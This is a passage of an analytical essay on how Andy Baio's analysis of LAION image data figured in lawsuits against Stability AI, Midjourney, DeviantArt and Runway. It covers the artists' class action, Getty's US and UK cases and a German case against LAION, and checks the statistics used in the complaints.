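In January 2023 three artists brought a class action in San Francisco against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, an online art community whose image generator, DreamUp, was built on Stable Diffusion. The artists were the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, the painter Kelly McKernan, and Karla Ortiz, who testified in the Senate that summer. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed on their behalf, takes statistics from Baio's essay and uses Baio and Willison's dataset browser to show that particular artists' work was in the training data.

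### The figures in the artists' complaint

Footnote 11 cites Baio for the statement that 47% of the images in LAION-Aesthetics came from 100 web domains. The sentences after it follow his essay closely and repeat its phrase "a huge source" for websites where users upload content. However, the lawyers apply the percentage to the wrong dataset. Two paragraphs earlier, they describe LAION-Aesthetics as a set of 600 million images, but Baio had counted domains in the 12 million with the highest scores. Because sources become more concentrated as the score rises, the percentage for the 600 million is probably lower.

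The lawyers made other careless mistakes about the dataset. They wrote that testers of Stable Diffusion had rated the images for beauty, but a model had predicted the ratings. They also called the dataset "version 2.5", apparently a misreading of "v2 5+", which means the second version, containing images with scores of 5 or more.

The concentration of sources could have helped the artists' case. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had said in an interview that nobody could trace a hundred million images to their owners. The artists' lawyers replied that many of the addresses came from "a small handful of websites" that keep records of ownership, so the companies could have traced many of the images. They cite nobody for this, though it fits the 47% figure. Baio's data only weakly support the conclusion that the owners could be traced, because an address on Pinterest, the largest source, gives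 little information about who owns the picture.

In the next paragraph of the complaint, the lawyers estimate that DeviantArt supplied one image in fifty, and that LAION-Aesthetics probably contains 3.3 million DeviantArt images. These figures are plainly inconsistent, because one-fiftieth of the dataset's 600 million images is 12 million.

Baio had counted 67,000 DeviantArt images among the 12.1 million in the browser, which is 0.55%, or about one in 180. At that rate, the full set of 600 million would contain about 3.3 million DeviantArt images. The browser held about one in fifty of the 600 million images, so the lawyers seem to have correctly multiplied Baio's count by fifty, then mistaken one in fifty for DeviantArt's share. This is an inference, since the paragraph has no citation, but it accounts for both numbers.

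Counting Wix's images as DeviantArt's gives a share close to the lawyers' but doesn't explain the 3.3 million. DeviantArt belongs to the website company Wix and stores members' pictures on a Wix domain, wixmp.com. Baio counted 189,000 images under Wix and 67,000 under DeviantArt, for a total of 256,000, or about one in 47. Anyone who had used that total would have estimated nearly 13 million DeviantArt images.

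Baio did not explain whether he counted pictures stored on wixmp.com as Wix's or DeviantArt's, so his count of 67,000 for DeviantArt may be too low. But his sample was biased towards art sites, which would inflate an estimate based on it. An estimate of 3.3 million could therefore be too low or too high.

Elsewhere in the same document, the lawyers wrote more cautiously that Stability AI had copied "thousands—and possibly millions" of images from DeviantArt. When they rewrote the complaint in November 2023, they dropped both figures and alleged only that DeviantArt was the source of "millions" of images in LAION-5B. They gave no source for that either, but it is very likely true. Two million images would be about one in 2,900 of LAION-5B, so the statement would hold even if DeviantArt's share there were sixteen times smaller than in the browser.

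### Finding individual works

The artists could not win the case with these percentages, because a copyright claim concerns particular works. In the United States, the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing. The artists needed evidence that their own pictures were in the data, and the browser was more useful for this than Baio's essay.

The original complaint links to search results as examples. For Andersen, who claimed over 200 works in the training data, it links to Have I Been Trained. For McKernan, who claimed over 30, it links to both Have I Been Trained and the browser. For Ortiz, who claimed at least twelve, it links only to the browser.

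Ortiz's link searched for the words "karla" and "ortiz" without the quotation marks Baio had recommended, so the results could include captions in which the two words appeared separately. This probably made little difference for a fairly unusual name. More importantly, a caption could name Ortiz even if the picture wasn't hers, so somebody still had to look through the results. Nobody can repeat the search now that the browser is offline.

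Judge William Orrick never had to decide whether the browser's results were good enough. Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* reports that in October 2023 he dismissed all but one of the claims and called the complaint "defective in numerous respects". According to the case summary *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the surviving claim was Andersen's direct copyright infringement claim against Stability AI. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works.

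The defendants had objected to Andersen's evidence too, because a search for her name on Have I Been Trained also returned hundreds of pictures that nobody had identified as hers. Orrick accepted the results as enough for that stage and let the defendants challenge them during discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. The search evidence that helped the case proceed came from Spawning's site, not the browser.

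The artists filed a new version a month later, with seven more plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, the AI company Runway. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) does not cite Baio or the browser anywhere in its 96 pages. The lawyers describe LAION's datasets from LAION's own papers and identify the artists' works with Have I Been Trained and LAION's search page. They admit that these searches may miss some works. An exhibit of more than a hundred pages shows each picture they found with its caption, its web address and any copyright registration.

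One example, a graphite drawing by Ortiz of a serf with greyhounds, shows why they were better off with embedding search. LAION's caption gives the title, size, material and exhibition exactly as they appear on Ortiz's website, but not her name, so a search for "Karla Ortiz" in the browser would have missed it. Baio's domain count would not have connected the drawing with her either, because her website stores its pictures on a server belonging to Squarespace, which hosts many people's websites.

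Greg Rutkowski joined the suit under his full first name, Grzegorz, and the lawyers note that some captions identify him by his DeviantArt username, "88grzes". Baio counted 15 captions by searching for the exact phrase "Greg Rutkowski", so his count left out captions that used only the username or the Polish form of Rutkowski's name. This is another reason to distrust the number, besides the small sample.

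The exhibit also shows how widely an artist's pictures spread online. The first nine entries for Gerald Brom, a painter and novelist, include images from Pinterest, Tumblr, a Russian magazine, a German book site and two pages of the fan site Fanpop. A count by domain would attribute all nine to other people's websites, though they all show work from two of Brom's books.

The law firm Manatt's *Artists’ Amended Complaint Against Generative AI Companies Passes Key Hurdles* reports that Orrick let the main copyright and trademark claims continue in August 2024. He dismissed others, including those about the removal of copyright information. The artists filed a second amended complaint that October, and the passage quoted in MLex's *Artists file second amended US copyright complaint against Stability AI* (2024) repeats the opening of the first one.

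PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the first expert reports in the artists' case are due on 8 December 2026. On 29 September 2027, Orrick will hear arguments on whether the artists can represent a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date, but wrote that he did not expect to grant further delays. If the experts need to estimate how many artists are in the class, they will probably use what the companies have disclosed rather than Baio's 2022 sample.

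### Getty's photographs

Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in London and the United States. News reports about the dispute used Baio's count of 15,000 Getty images to indicate how much of Getty's work was in the data. In its American complaint of February 2023, Getty alleged a far higher number, accusing Stability AI of copying over 12 million of its photographs. The complaint listed 7,216 of these individually, according to the summary *Getty v. Stability AI*. The browser also held 12 million images, but this is a coincidence.

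If Baio's count is scaled up to test Getty's allegation, the result depends almost entirely on which dataset it is scaled up to and whether iStock is included. Getty owns iStock, and Baio counted another 23,000 images from it.

| Scaled up to | Getty Images alone | Getty Images and iStock |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million images scoring 5 or more | 0.7 million | 1.9 million |
| 2.32 billion images with English captions | 2.9 million | 7.3 million |
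| All 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B | 7.3 million | 18.4 million |

The results range from under one million to over 18 million, so they could be used to confirm Getty's figure as easily as to refute it. The calculation also assumes that Getty's share is the same everywhere, which is unlikely.

Stock agencies usually print their names across the pictures they show for free, and Stable Diffusion's developers filtered out watermarked images only in some of the later training. Getty's previews may well therefore have been much more common in the first stage. Users reported generated pictures with distorted Getty watermarks, which suggests that the model was trained on many pictures with those watermarks.

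Baio's count would also be too low as a measure of Getty's pictures, even within the 12 million, because it sorts images by domain. Newspapers and blogs license Getty's photographs and publish them on their own pages, usually without the watermark, so those copies are counted under the newspaper's or blog's domain. Duplicate rows would make the count too high. To find out how many of its works Stability AI had copied, Getty would have to compare its own catalog with the images themselves.

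Stability AI put footnote 11 of the artists' complaint into the American case file. In May 2023 the company asked the court in Delaware to dismiss Getty's case or transfer it to Northern California, and it attached the complaint as an exhibit, according to Justia's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023). The exhibit showed that a related case was already under way in California. Because Stability AI filed it, it is not evidence that Getty relied on Baio. Getty dropped the Delaware case in August 2025 and filed a new one in San Francisco.

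The London case reached judgment first, on 4 November 2025, and the number of Getty images in the training data hardly affected the result. Stability AI had admitted using at least some images from Getty's websites. But British copyright law covers copying in Britain, and during the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there. Counting the domains the images came from could not have provided that evidence, because it doesn't show where anyone downloaded them.

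Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy in principle, but she rejected the claim because the model had never stored Getty's photographs. Getty won only a small part of its trademark claim, over watermarks that some early versions had reproduced. In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

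### Testing the data laundering argument

Baio argued that a company can avoid responsibility by having a nonprofit or university collect its data. The lawsuits offer some evidence on whether that works, even if no one involved had read his argument.

The amended complaint calls the image generators "copyright-laundering devices", which the lawyers say give customers the benefits of art without the cost of artists. Baio also used the laundering metaphor, but to make a different argument, so its use in the complaint is not evidence that the lawyers borrowed it from him.

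The artists' lawyers collected statements about LAION's funding by Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive of Stability AI. In March 2022 he called himself "the biggest backer of LAION". In August he wrote that he had funded LAION and described its work as the dataset underlying Stable Diffusion. After the artists sued, he wrote that his company had funded neither LAION nor CompVis, the Munich research group that trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, and had no influence on either.

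The earlier statements are more credible because LAION's own paper names Stability AI as a sponsor, and Mostaque was not yet facing a lawsuit when he made them. They support Baio's account of who paid, but they don't show that Stability AI controlled what LAION did. The original complaint went further, alleging that LAION-5B existed only because Stability AI paid for it. The lawyers left that allegation out of the new version.

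LAION's lists contain only the web addresses of pictures, so anyone who trains a model on them has to download the pictures first. The artists therefore accuse Stability AI of making its own copies when it trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 and a later version called XL, and they accuse Runway of doing so for version 1.5. On this theory, it doesn't matter that a nonprofit compiled the lists, and the artists did not sue LAION.

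Version 1.4, released to the public in August 2022, is harder for the artists' lawyers to deal with. They attribute its training to CompVis, which they did not sue either, and DeviantArt used it in DreamUp without further training. The copyright claim against DeviantArt therefore depends on showing that the finished model is itself a copy of the artists' pictures, much like the claim that Getty lost in London. The division of labor that Baio described does seem to make a company harder to sue here, but Orrick has allowed the copyright claims against all four companies, including DeviantArt, to continue.

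In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued the nonprofit LAION in Hamburg for downloading one of his pictures, a watermarked preview on a stock agency's website, to check it against its caption. German law lets research organizations copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they do not pursue commercial aims. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that this exception protected LAION, even though companies might later use the dataset to train commercial models.

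That looks like a good example of what Baio was worried about, but German law partly addresses the problem. A research organization loses the protection if a company has a decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with Stability AI, but the court found he had not shown that these conditions were met. Preferential access would be especially hard to show for a dataset that anybody could download for free.

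The appeal court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 and allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The Hamburg court relied on the research exception and on a general exception for data mining, which also applies to businesses. Owners can reserve their rights under the general exception, but for online works the reservation must be machine-readable. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading, but the court was not satisfied that software could have read and interpreted the prohibition in 2021.

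The second ground weakens the data laundering argument, at least in Germany. If a company could have downloaded Kneschke's picture under the general exception, it did not need a nonprofit to do so. The ruling covers only LAION's copying to build the dataset, so it does not settle whether Stability AI could lawfully copy the same picture to train a model. It also does not bind American judges, who would have to apply fair use.
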